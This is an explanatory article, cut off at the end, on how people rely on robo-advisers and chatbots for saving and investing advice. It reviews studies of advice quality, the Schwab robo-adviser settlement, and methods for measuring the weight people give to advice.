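# Calibrating human reliance on AI advice: evidence from financial advising

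## Automated financial advisers and the two ways of misjudging them

Automated financial advice is guidance on saving and investing that software produces for an individual client. The older kind comes from robo-advisers, online services that use a client's questionnaire answers to choose an investment portfolio and usually manage it afterwards. The newer kind comes from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions about money in conversation. Clients can misjudge either kind by following its advice when they would have done better alone, or by dismissing advice that would have helped them.

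Firms have sold automated investment advice for almost two decades, but it has not displaced human advisers, despite early forecasts that it would. Morningstar (2025), an investment research company, cited estimates that digital advice services held between $634 billion and $754 billion in 2024, roughly 2% of a US retail market of $36.8 trillion. Established fund companies and brokers copied the technology and now dominate the field.

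### How a robo-adviser works

A new client starts with an online questionnaire. It usually covers the client's goals, income, other assets and tolerance for risk, and when the client will need the money, according to the *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities markets regulator. Some services ask a handful of questions and others more than a dozen, and Morningstar found no consensus on what to ask. Many ask how likely the client is to sell if the market falls. Betterment, an American robo-adviser, puts more emphasis on how much money the client will need and when.

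The software uses the client's answers to assign a risk level. E-Trade's service has six levels, Fidelity's eight and Wells Fargo's nine. The plans are less tailored than the questionnaire might suggest. D'Acunto and Rossi (2020) point out in *Robo-Advising* that clients in the same category receive the same plan, and that most services disregard things like an upcoming university bill. Clients are also mostly responsible for reporting any change in their circumstances.

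Each risk level has its own portfolio, with a fixed split between shares and bonds. A client who can tolerate large swings might get 90% shares and 10% bonds, a moderate client 60% and 40%, and a cautious client 40% and 60%. The software usually buys exchange-traded funds for both portions. These funds trade like a single share and mostly track a market index at low cost. Fidelity's service uses six stock and bond funds, while Schwab's uses more than 50.

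As prices move, the portfolio drifts away from its intended division. Many services rebalance once a major holding has drifted by a certain amount, such as 5 percentage points. Suppose a client invests $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 25% while the bonds stay at the same price. Shares now make up $7,500 of the $11,500 account, or about 65%. The software sells $600 of shares and buys bonds with the money to restore the 60/40 division. In most services the intended division doesn't change until the client retakes the questionnaire or picks another level, though Betterment and Vanguard also offer plans that shift gradually towards safer holdings as the client's goal approaches.

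The median automated adviser in Morningstar's survey charged 0.25% of the client's assets a year, compared with about 1% for a traditional adviser. On a $20,000 account, that is $50 instead of $200, before the costs of the funds themselves. Flat fees can take a much larger share of small accounts. Acorns, a service for people who save in small amounts, charges at least $3 a month, which Morningstar calculated as 2.53% a year of its estimated average account of $1,425.

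Services also differ in how much they leave to the client. Those for long-term saving typically ask the client to approve an initial plan and then trade without asking again, so D'Acunto and Rossi suggest calling them "robo-managers". Services for people who trade individual shares usually wait for the client's consent to each trade. For example, a large Indian brokerage offered its customers a tool that takes forecasts of each share's return from the brokerage's analysts and uses three years of daily prices to estimate how the shares move together. It then looks for the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above a safe rate of interest, divided by the standard deviation of the return. Because small errors in the estimates can produce very lopsided portfolios, the tool also moderates extreme estimates and rules out bets on falling prices. The customer sees the resulting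 list of purchases and sales and can either carry out the whole list with one click or carry out none of it.

### Chatbots, and professionals who use AI

A chatbot's client writes whatever seems relevant instead of filling in a fixed questionnaire, and a large language model (a program that generates text after training on vast amounts of it) replies in prose. The client then has to carry out the advice, and may first have to convert it into dollar amounts. To simulate people who follow a chatbot's recommendations, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, needed a second language model to translate the text into amounts to save and invest. They also note that, unlike robo-adviser firms, developers of general-purpose models do not optimise their software to improve household finances.

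Robo-advisers and AI chatbots also differ in their legal duties. US robo-advisers must register as investment advisers, which makes them fiduciaries with a duty to act in the client's interest. D'Acunto and Rossi report doubts, however, about whether a short questionnaire can satisfy the duty of care. Certified financial planners also have a legal responsibility to give the most fitting advice. AI tools have no such responsibility, as Morga reported in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026), and people who act on a chatbot's answer bear the consequences themselves.

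D'Acunto and Rossi use the term "super adviser" for a human professional who produces plans with robo-advising tools and remains the client's only point of contact. The professional must decide how far to follow the software, and the client must decide how far to follow the professional. Services that combine software with human advice are common. By January 2025 Morningstar could find only one robo-adviser that offered no human advice, and at Vanguard's hybrid service a human adviser can override some of the algorithm's allocations.

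### How many people use AI for money questions

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance vary widely, and most come from firms with something to sell. Gallup surveyed 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, in partnership with Edward Jones, a financial services firm whose business relies on human advisers. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that three-quarters of them had sought financial guidance in the past year. Of those, 18% had used AI tools, 32% a professional adviser and 73% their own internet research. That means about 13 or 14% of all adults surveyed had used AI for this purpose. AI use was highest among Gen Z and millennial guidance-seekers, at about a quarter, compared with 7% of baby boomers.

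A 2026 study by the asset manager Fidelity International found that 23% of UK retail investors used generative AI to support investment decisions. According to International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*, the figure was 36% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5% among those over 55. Surveys from 2025 by Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, and J.D. Power, an American market research firm, found much higher numbers. Choukhmane and colleagues cite these surveys when they state that around half of US and UK adults use language models for financial guidance.

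Growth in use cannot explain the gap, because the larger figures are the earlier ones. Differences in wording probably explain much of it, since a person who once asked a chatbot what an index fund is may count as a user in one survey but not in another. The safest conclusion is that a substantial minority now consult AI about money, and that fewer let its advice influence an investment.

Gallup also found that only 3% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise at managing money. About three in ten had at least some confidence in it, compared with 79% for financial advisers. People evidently use sources they do not much trust.

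### Reliance, trust and the two errors

Suppose a client with $10,000 wants a fund that tracks an index of US shares. The two funds on offer hold the same shares in the same proportions, but the cheap one charges 0.05% a year and the expensive one 0.75%. The client's software recommends one of them.

Suppose the client would have bought the expensive fund on their own because the local bank sells it, and the software recommends the cheap one. If the client ignores the recommendation, they give up about $70 in the first year. This is under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that is better than what the person would have done alone. Now suppose the client would have found the cheap fund without help, but the software recommends the expensive one, perhaps because the software's owner collects the fee. Buying the expensive fund on that recommendation is over-reliance, which means following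 advice that is worse than the person's own choice.

Both definitions depend on what the client would have done without the advice, which an outsider usually cannot see. If the client had firmly decided to buy the cheap fund before the software recommended it, the client appears to have followed the advice, although it had no effect. Reliance is the extent to which advice changes or settles what a person does. It can be partial, as when the client splits the money between the funds.

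Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. The same client might rate the software eight out of ten and still leave the $10,000 in a bank account, or rate it three out of ten and accept its choice to avoid an evening of reading. A survey on trust is therefore weak evidence about reliance, and the Gallup figures show how much the two can differ.

Reliance on advice is calibrated when it rises and falls with the quality of the advice. It cannot be judged from a single purchase, because a client who accepts everything will look well calibrated as long as the advice is good. A test therefore needs both good and bad recommendations, and some sign by which a careful person could tell them apart. Where no such sign exists, some over-reliance may be acceptable. If software beats the client's own choice in nine cases out of ten, the sums at stake are similar,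 and the bad case looks like the others, the client does best by following the advice every time and accepting one mistake in ten.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two psychology papers seem to disagree about which error people are more likely to make. In five paid forecasting studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph and then gave everyone the same advice. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice on average if they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they believed it came from other people.

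"Algorithm aversion" has come to mean preferring one's own or another person's judgment to that of an algorithm that does at least as well. "Algorithm appreciation" means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. The findings conflict less than they appear to. Dietvorst and colleagues studied the effect of seeing a model err, and Logg and colleagues point out that participants in those 2015 studies who had no experience of either forecaster chose the model more often than the human. Participants in the photograph experiment saw no track record.

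People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. People tend to favour their own opinions over advice, and in most of the 2015 studies the human forecaster was the participant. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for an algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who make forecasts regularly, which made their estimates less accurate. But favouring one's own opinion cannot fully explain the loss of faith in the model, because Dietvorst and colleagues found the same loss when the alternative was another participant's forecast.

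Both findings are about under-reliance. The statistical model in the 2015 studies beat the human forecasters on average, so people who refused it were under-relying. In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so participants who moved less than halfway towards the advice were also under-relying, even though they showed appreciation for the algorithm. Testing for over-reliance would require an experiment that gives people bad advice and measures whether they follow it.

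### Why study this in finance

The tasks in those experiments involved business students, airline passengers and photographs, with a few dollars at stake. Financial decisions affect how people live in retirement, and brokerages record what a client held before the advice arrived, what the software recommended and what the client then did. Researchers also know a good deal about how people invest without help, which makes it easier to tell whether advice has changed anything. D'Acunto and Rossi note that the median client of a large US brokerage held three stocks in the 1990s, and that investors tend to sell shares that have gained sooner than shares that have lost, which is called the disposition effect.

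Finance also has some options that are provably inferior. The expensive index fund above is a dominated option, meaning that it pays less than an available alternative whatever happens. If the two funds differ only in their fees, an investor who preferred the cheap fund but buys the expensive one on the software's recommendation has made an error that neither their preferences nor their predictions can justify.

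Most financial choices are less clear-cut. Whether 60% in shares is better than 40% depends on the client's circumstances and tolerance for risk. D'Acunto and Rossi note that investors hire human advisers largely for reasons other than returns, including to gain peace of mind and to hand decisions to someone else. A client who accepts a slightly lower return in exchange for those things may be relying on the adviser sensibly.

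Luck is the greater difficulty because it can hide which adviser is better. One adviser's portfolios might earn an average of 2 percentage points a year more than another's, with a standard deviation of 10 points in the yearly gap. If the gaps are normally distributed and independent from year to year, the better adviser will still come out behind in 42% of single years and has a 26% chance of being behind after ten. The expected gap would take about a century to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The forecasters in the 2015 experiments could compare a prediction with the right answer within seconds, but an investor who tries to learn the same way from last year's statement will often drop the better adviser.

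## How good robo-advice and chatbot advice are

The more advice improves on what a client would do alone, the more closely the client should follow it. Past returns are a poor measure of that improvement, because it can take decades to tell a better adviser from a lucky one. Researchers therefore judge advice mainly by how well it spreads risk, how much return it offers for the risk, what it costs and whether it suits the client, all of which they can check sooner.

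### Four yardsticks

A diversified portfolio spreads money across many companies, so no single company can do it much harm. Suppose each share on a market has a standard deviation of 30% a year, and the returns on any two shares have a correlation of 0.3. (A correlation of 0 means that two returns are unrelated, and 1 means that they move in step.) A portfolio of one share has a standard deviation of 30%. Splitting the money equally between two shares lowers this to about 24%, ten shares lower it to 18%, and a hundred to just under 17%. Adding more shares would never bring it below 16%, because the remaining risk comes from movements of the whole market. Finance researchers call the risk that diversification can remove idiosyncratic risk. In standard theory, investors earn no extra return for bearing this risk, so removing it doesn't lower a client's expected return.

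The Sharpe ratio, which the Indian brokerage's tool maximises, combines return and risk:

*Sharpe ratio = (expected return − safe rate of interest) ÷ standard deviation of the return*

If savings accounts pay 2%, a portfolio with an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 15% has a ratio of 0.33. A portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% has a ratio of 0.40, so it offers more return above the savings rate for each unit of risk. A client who finds either portfolio too risky can keep half the money in a savings account, which halves both the return above the savings rate and the standard deviation and leaves the ratio unchanged. A high ratio therefore doesn't show that a client is taking the right amount of risk. A 30-year-old and an 80-year-old might hold portfolios with the same ratio even though one of them has far too much in shares.

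Fees are easier to judge because the client knows them in advance. Suppose two clients each invest $20,000 for 30 years in portfolios that earn 6% a year before the adviser's fee. One pays a robo-adviser 0.25% a year and keeps 5.75%, while the other pays a traditional adviser 1% and keeps 5%.

*$20,000 × 1.0575³⁰ ≈ $107,000*

*$20,000 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ $86,400*

The gap between the two clients grows to about $20,600, which is more than either invested. The client with the more expensive adviser finishes with 19% less, and that percentage would barely change if the portfolios earned 3% or 9% instead. To justify its price, the more expensive advice would have to add about 0.75 percentage points to the annual return, or be worth that much to the client in some other way.

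How well advice fits the client's circumstances is the hardest aspect of quality to score. Economists often judge fit against life cycle theory, which describes how a person should save and invest from first job to death to keep their standard of living steady. Under this theory, people should save for bad years, own a broad range of shares, and keep a smaller portion of their money in shares later in life, when fewer years of wages remain to make up for losses. Other researchers compare the software's advice with what human professionals recommend for the same client, though the professionals may be wrong too.

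### What robo-advisers did for their clients

One of the first measurements came from a study of the Indian brokerage's share-picking tool. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) found that customers who had held few shares gained the most from the tool. According to the working-paper version (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018), about 12,700 customers used it between July 2015 and January 2017, typically once. The researchers compared each customer's account in the month before first use with the month after.

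Customers who had owned one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held. Those who had owned more than ten ended up with slightly fewer, probably because the tool cannot bet on falling prices and gives unattractive stocks a weight of zero. Across all customers, the standard deviation of returns, measured relative to the market's, fell by an average of about 2 percentage points a year. The least diversified customers saw the largest drop, and their returns also improved. Customers who had held more than ten stocks saw no significant change in returns, but they traded more and paid the brokerage more in fees.

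Customers also showed a weaker disposition effect after they started using the tool. Before, they were about 2 percentage points more likely to sell a share that had gained than one that had lost, and afterwards this gap was about 0.6 points smaller. Part of the change may be mechanical, because the tool's trades do not depend on the price the customer paid.

However, comparing people who choose to use a robo-adviser with those who don't can make a useless service look good, because the users may already have been better investors. Users of the Indian tool had been more active and more successful than other customers before they used it. They had logged in to their accounts more often and held more shares (a median of 11, against 5), and the shares they had bought trailed the market by less after three months (2.6%, against 3.6% for non-users).

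Comparing clients with their earlier selves removes that problem, but the timing of adoption can still distort the result. A client who has just decided to sort out a neglected portfolio may open the tool and buy several new shares in the same week, and might have bought them without it. D'Acunto and colleagues addressed this using the brokerage's telephone records. On certain days, its human advisers called clients to promote the tool. The researchers compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients whom the same advisers called that day but who didn't pick up. The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second.

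This comparison provides weaker evidence that the tool improved diversification. Neither the number of shares nor the risk of the portfolio changed significantly on average, although clients who had held few shares did add more. Returns rose by 3.1 percentage points relative to the market in a single month. Diversification is unlikely to explain this, because it lowers risk but does not in itself raise the expected return. The rise could be luck, as the estimate is based on only 542 clients. It could also reflect the tool's reliance on three years of past prices, which D'Acunto and colleagues say is likely to favour shares that have recently risen.

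The telephone comparison does not fully remove self-selection either. The clients in the first group had answered and agreed to try the tool, while those in the second group had no chance to refuse. Comparing everyone the advisers reached with everyone they missed would have been less biased, though including clients who answered and declined would have diluted the effect.

### A large American service

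The Indian tool chose individual shares, which most robo-advisers do not. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) studied a more typical service, Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, then the largest in the world. It puts clients mostly into cheap index funds and trades for them automatically. Each new client also spoke to a human adviser, who explained the plan, so the results are for software and human help combined. Utkus had worked at Vanguard, and Rossi was an unpaid consultant there to use the data.

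The study followed 55,202 people who had managed their own Vanguard accounts, joined the service between 2015 and 2017 and stayed for at least six months. Their median age was 65 and their median account was about $408,000, so they were much older and richer than the typical person asking a chatbot about money. Their portfolios changed a great deal:

| Average across clients | Before joining | Six months after |
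|---|---|---|
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Fund money in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Fund money in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Yearly cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

Rossi and Utkus judged the new portfolios by expected rather than actual performance. They used returns since 1990 to estimate how strongly each holding moves with a world share index, then calculated the expected return and risk of each client's portfolio six months before and six months after joining. This avoids mistaking a good half-year in the markets for good advice, but the results depend on their model of returns.

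The average Sharpe ratio rose 16%, from 0.329 to 0.382. The gain came entirely from lower risk. The average standard deviation fell from 9.3% to 7.8%, while the expected return above the safe rate fell from 3.2% to 3.0%. With a US share index as the benchmark, the ratio rose 12%.

Costs take away much of this gain. Fund costs fell by 0.13 percentage points, but the service charged a separate fee of 0.30% on accounts below $5 million, so an average client's total costs rose. For the median account, the fee was about $1,220 a year and the saving on funds about $530. The study's expected returns depend only on how the holdings move with the index, so they leave out both costs. A rough correction is to deduct fund costs from the average expected returns before and after joining, and the advisory fee from the average after joining. Dividing the results by the average standard deviations gives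 a ratio of 0.32 before joining and 0.34 afterwards, compared with 0.35 and 0.39 without the correction.

The fee also paid for things the ratio does not measure, such as a retirement plan. Rossi and Utkus estimate that clients saved about six hours a year, worth roughly $450. That value assumes the clients still earned about $72 an hour, but many of them had probably retired.

The study deals with self-selection less fully than the Indian one. Rossi and Utkus describe their results as descriptive, not causal. Their main defence is that an algorithm the clients had never seen made the changes, so it is unlikely that 55,000 people would have chosen the same few funds on their own in the month they joined. This is convincing about what caused the portfolio changes but less convincing about how much the clients gained, because someone who had decided to get help might otherwise have bought a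 single balanced fund and got most of the benefit at a lower cost.

They also found that clients built up cash in the months just before joining, which would have made the old portfolios look worse than usual. Measuring from the sixth month before joining avoids most of that distortion. An earlier draft, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), used actual returns instead. Clients' yearly Sharpe ratios were 0.014 below the US market's in the six months before joining and 0.115 above in the six months after. The improvement remained when they adjusted for the decision to sign up.

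Only 31% of the people who considered the service joined it. People with expensive funds, volatile portfolios and little invested abroad were more likely to join. Since these people had the most to gain, the average benefit among clients probably overstates how much the service would have helped those who turned it down.

### Robo-advice that served the provider

A portfolio can score well on diversification and advertised fees and still favour the firm that designed it. In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged three subsidiaries of the brokerage Charles Schwab over the cash in their robo-adviser's portfolios. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) reported that the portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash from March 2015 to November 2018. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction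 methodology" determined the amount. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reported that Schwab's own analyses showed this allocation would earn clients less under most market conditions.

Schwab had a financial reason to keep clients' money in cash. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2022) explained that the company moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Suppose a client has a $20,000 portfolio with 15% in cash, and the bank earns 2 percentage points more on loans than it pays the client. The firm makes $60 a year from the client's $3,000 in cash. That is 0.3% of the account, slightly more than the median robo-adviser's fee, and it would not appear on the client's list of charges.

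The subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the charges. Insurance Journal's *Charles Schwab Subsidiaries to Pay $187 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022) noted that clients would usually have made less money for the same risk because of the cash. Signing up may still have been right for people who would otherwise have left everything in a bank account, since they could do better with 15% in cash and the rest in funds, but anyone who would have bought the same funds directly did worse. Neither group could have detected the problem from the questionnaire or the portfolio's returns. The same conflict can arise with a chatbot, whose operator could tell it to promote a worse fund.

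### Chatbot advice on saving and investing

Robo-advisers have records of what their clients bought, but people who consult a chatbot act on its advice elsewhere, if at all, so researchers mostly study the advice itself. Choukhmane and colleagues wanted to know what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice for life. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to divide their savings between shares and safer options. In the 952 responses they kept, the first message averaged 43 words and the other two averaged 27 each. Only a third of respondents mentioned dollar amounts when they described their finances.

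The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to at most 90, using US data on wages, job losses, taxes and investment returns. For each year of a simulated life, the program drew a set of messages written by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status. It replaced the personal details with those of the simulated person and sent the result to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. A second model converted the reply into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. In one case, a 26-year-old earning $68,810 before tax, with savings of $24,380, asked how to enjoy life more without sacrificing those savings. The second model converted GPT-5.2's advice into $44,378 of spending that year, $5,400 for bonds and similar savings, and $12,445 for diversified share funds. The simulation then drew that year's investment returns and any change in employment, and repeated the process for age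 27.

On the broad questions, GPT-5.2's advice was better than what respondents reported doing. A third of respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Nearly all the simulated people who followed the advice every year owned shares, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. They held about 65% of their wealth in shares on average, mostly through diversified funds, and this percentage fell after about age 45, as the theory recommends. By retirement about half also held some crypto, gold or similar assets, but these made up only 2–3% of their wealth.

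Following the advice for a single year would have a much smaller effect. Given respondents' actual finances, it would raise the proportion who owned shares by 5 to 10 percentage points and the average amount in shares by about 5 points. The larger gains require following the advice for decades, which few people will do.

The advice was weaker on details. It encouraged people to save more than the theory can easily justify. Economists describe patience with a discount factor. A person with a factor of 0.96 values satisfaction next year at 96% of the same satisfaction now. The factor that best matched GPT-5.2's advice was 1.034, as if clients cared more about next year than about this one. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest a high target could make sense if people tend to save less than they intend. But a client who hit the target exactly would live more frugally than necessary.

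GPT-5.2 also relied on rules of thumb. Almost a third of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. In retirement, more than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were no higher than 4% of the client's assets, in line with a rule that many financial advisers use, while withdrawals in the model of ideal behaviour were almost never that low. When a job loss cut income by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion, even for people with ample savings. In the ideal model, spending barely fell, since covering such periods is one of the main purposes of savings.

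The last weakness is rebalancing, which most robo-advisers do automatically. GPT-5.2 mostly told people where to put new savings and left their existing savings alone, so their portfolios drifted with the market almost one for one. A client whose shares had risen sharply could end up carrying far more risk than they originally chose. An earlier study of actual households found about half as much drift.

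A more detailed message reduced some of these problems. When it listed all the client's finances and asked for professional life cycle planning, GPT-5.2 relied less on round numbers and cut spending less after a job loss. The implied discount factor fell to 0.99. The portfolios still drifted, so missing information cannot explain the drift. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra showed the same broad strengths and weaknesses when given the respondents' messages.

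### When the question is which shares to buy

Chatbots did much worse when researchers asked them to pick shares. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several models for recommendations every day from August 2025. Sometimes they asked for a set of shares to beat a market index over the next year, and sometimes they told the model to manage an existing portfolio. They recorded each answer before anyone knew the outcome, so the models could not have learned it in training.

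According to Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the paper, ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 companies and put 18–20% of the money into one of them, the chipmaker Nvidia. Gemini's portfolios held a median of only 4.5 stocks. Across the models, chip companies made up about 41% of the portfolios on average. The portfolios had an average beta of 1.6, so they tended to move 1.6% for every 1% move in the market. ChatGPT's portfolio became even more concentrated as the chatbot continued to manage it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026).

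Media attention seems to have driven many of the choices. The recommended companies appeared in an average of 156,800 news articles, almost ten times as many as the average company in the researchers' database. A famous company can still be a good investment, but other investors read the same news, so its share price usually reflects that news already.

Over six months, the recommended shares beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by about 1.7 percentage points. When Carlin and colleagues compared them with shares of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. The models had mostly picked kinds of shares that were doing well at the time. The researchers call their report preliminary, and less than a year of data could not rule out a modest skill at picking shares, but the report does show that the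 portfolios exposed clients to a lot of avoidable risk.

This result differs from the lifetime simulations, in which a chatbot recommended mostly diversified funds. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the difference probably comes mainly from the questions. Choukhmane's respondents asked how to divide their savings, while Carlin and colleagues asked for shares that would beat an index. A human adviser might have replied that most people should not try to beat an index. The models generally followed the request, so a client who starts with a bad plan may receive detailed help in carrying it out.

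### Chatbots compared with professional advisers

Both of those studies compared chatbots with theory or the market. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), a preprint in *Financial advice behavior*, compared them with professional financial advisers. In late 2019 and early 2020, 190 private-bank advisers in Western Europe read descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and, for each client, chose one of seven portfolios numbered from safest to riskiest. Language models later read the same descriptions and chose from the same portfolios. The preprint covers two models, and the published version covers nine.

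Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) estimates that a client who invested £100,000 for 20 years would end up with about £230,700 under the average human recommendation and about £189,100, or 18% less, under the most cautious AI setup.

This caution can be called excessive because it added little safety. In the preprint, moving one step down the scale of portfolios reduced the expected return by about 1 percentage point a year, but long-term volatility by only about 0.35 points. These figures come from forecasts for each type of investment. If the forecasts are too optimistic about shares, caution sacrifices less return than estimated.

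Fees almost eliminate the human advantage. With a typical fee of 1% a year, the human adviser's client would finish with about £190,300, only £1,200 more than the most cautious model's client. If the adviser charged more than 1.03%, even that model's client would finish with more. The calculation assumes that the chatbot's client pays nothing and follows the advice perfectly for 20 years, with no one to talk to in a crash.

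The human recommendations may also have been wrong. Advisers who held more shares themselves tended to have real clients who held more shares, and to some extent they also recommended more shares for the fictional clients. In the preprint, Gemini showed this bias strongly when the researchers included an adviser's personal details in its instructions, and almost not at all when they left the details out. ChatGPT showed almost none either way. When a chatbot's recommendation differs from a human adviser's, the chatbot's may therefore be the better one.

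AI advice is not always too cautious either. Some newer models in the published study recommended more risk than the human advisers, and GPT-5.2 in one setup closely matched the overall spread of human choices. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann concluded that language models reinforce investors' biases and make their portfolios riskier, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Be careful! Financial advice from AI comes with risks* (2025). A client who adds risk to every recommendation after hearing that AI is too cautious could make a good recommendation worse.

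### Differences between clients and between questions

A model's recommendations can be right on average but wrong for individual clients, as when it recommends portfolio 4 both to a client who should hold portfolio 2 and to one who should hold portfolio 6. Baeckström and Matkovskyy found a milder form of this problem, in which the models' recommendations varied less in response to differences between clients than the advisers' did. They conclude that anyone testing a model should check its advice client by client.

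Chatbots also give different answers to the same client. Choukhmane and colleagues sent each respondent's messages to GPT-5.2 five times and converted each reply into amounts. For the median respondent, the recommended portion in shares had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across the five attempts, or $6,500 on a portfolio of $100,000. Recommended spending varied by $3,220 a year. Most of this variation came from the advice rather than the conversion. A client can detect this inconsistency by asking the same question several times in new conversations. Consistent answers would be only weak evidence that the advice is right, though, because a model can make the same mistake every time, as GPT-5.2 did with rebalancing.

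The way clients write also affects the advice. The researchers repeated their lifetime simulations using messages from only one group at a time, with identical wages and market returns. Messages from people who got at least one question wrong on a five-question test of financial knowledge led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than messages from people who got them all right, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares. Messages from people who had not recently used AI for financial guidance led to 5.7% less wealth than messages from those who had, mainly because it told them to save less. The people least able to spot poor advice may therefore also be the most likely to write messages that produce it, though less wealth doesn't always mean worse advice, since some people want to take less risk.

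For women the gap was 4.1%, and the researchers could separate two causes. They took messages that gave no hint of the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Messages written by women received recommendations with about 1 percentage point less in diversified share funds in a given year, whichever label they carried. The female label reduced the amount by a further half a percentage point. The first effect might reflect real differences in what people want, but the second is difficult to defend as tailoring, because only the label had changed. Labels for race had almost no effect.

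Robo-advisers are more predictable, and a client can often tell in advance whether they are likely to help. At Vanguard, Rossi and Utkus used a machine-learning method to find which clients' Sharpe ratios improved most. The portion clients had held in shares before joining accounted for 78% of the method's explanatory power, far more than age, gender or number of trades. Clients who had held no shares improved by almost 0.3, while those who had already held a substantial amount gained much less. Someone with most of their savings in cash, or in two or three companies, therefore has good reason to take robo-advice seriously, while someone who already owns cheap index funds has less to gain from paying for it. The exception is someone who holds cash for a purpose, such as buying a house next year. Following the advice would raise their Sharpe ratio, but they might not have the money when they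 needed it.

The kind of question is the best available clue to whether a client should follow a chatbot's advice. The evidence favours following it on whether to build an emergency fund or own a broad share fund. It favours caution when the chatbot names individual shares, sets spending after a job loss or leaves an old portfolio alone. Clients have much less evidence to help them tell good advice from bad within each kind of question. Choukhmane and colleagues report the improvement over respondents' own behaviour as averages by age, which could include many people whom the advice would make worse off. For example, if advice gains nine clients $1,000 each and loses a tenth client $5,000, the average gain is still $400, even though the tenth client should have refused the advice.

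## Measuring whether people rely on advice too much or too little

Researchers have two main ways to find out what people would have done without advice. They can ask people for an answer before giving advice, or advise only some people and compare them with the rest.

### First answer, advice, final answer

In most experiments, a participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Psychologists call this procedure the judge–advisor system, and they used it to study human advice long before they applied it to AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI when they should, and 20 of them asked for a first answer before showing the advice.

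If the answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance between the first answer and the advice that the final answer covers:

*Weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

Suppose a client plans to hold 40% of their savings in shares, a robo-adviser recommends 60%, and the client settles on 45%.

*(45 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.25*

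A client who moves a quarter of the way toward the advice has a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the client ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it in full.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. People gave advice an average weight of 0.37 when researchers described the adviser in neutral terms, 0.48 when the description suggested high-quality advice and 0.32 when it suggested low-quality advice. An adviser's reputation therefore has only a small effect on how much weight people give the advice.

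Whether 0.37 is too low depends on how accurate the two parties are. Suppose a client and an adviser each estimate how much the client will spend per month in retirement. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

*Best weight = (client's typical error)² ÷ [(client's typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]*

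If the client and adviser are equally accurate, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5. If the client is typically wrong by $1,000 and the adviser by $500, the best weight is 0.8, and the combined estimate is typically wrong by about $450. A client who gives the advice a weight of only 0.3 will typically be wrong by about $720. That client would do better to adopt the advice in full and typically be wrong by $500.

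The measure fails when the advice equals the first answer, because the formula then divides by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking among patients with schizophrenia, excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason. Excluding these answers can hide a real effect, because a client who was unsure about a 60% allocation may commit to it once the software recommends the same figure.

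Advice that is very close to the first answer causes a related problem because it can inflate the weight. If the client starts at 59%, the adviser recommends 60% and the client ends at 62%, the weight is 3. Researchers commonly count any value above 1 as 1. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, people overshoot the advice in about 6% of cases.

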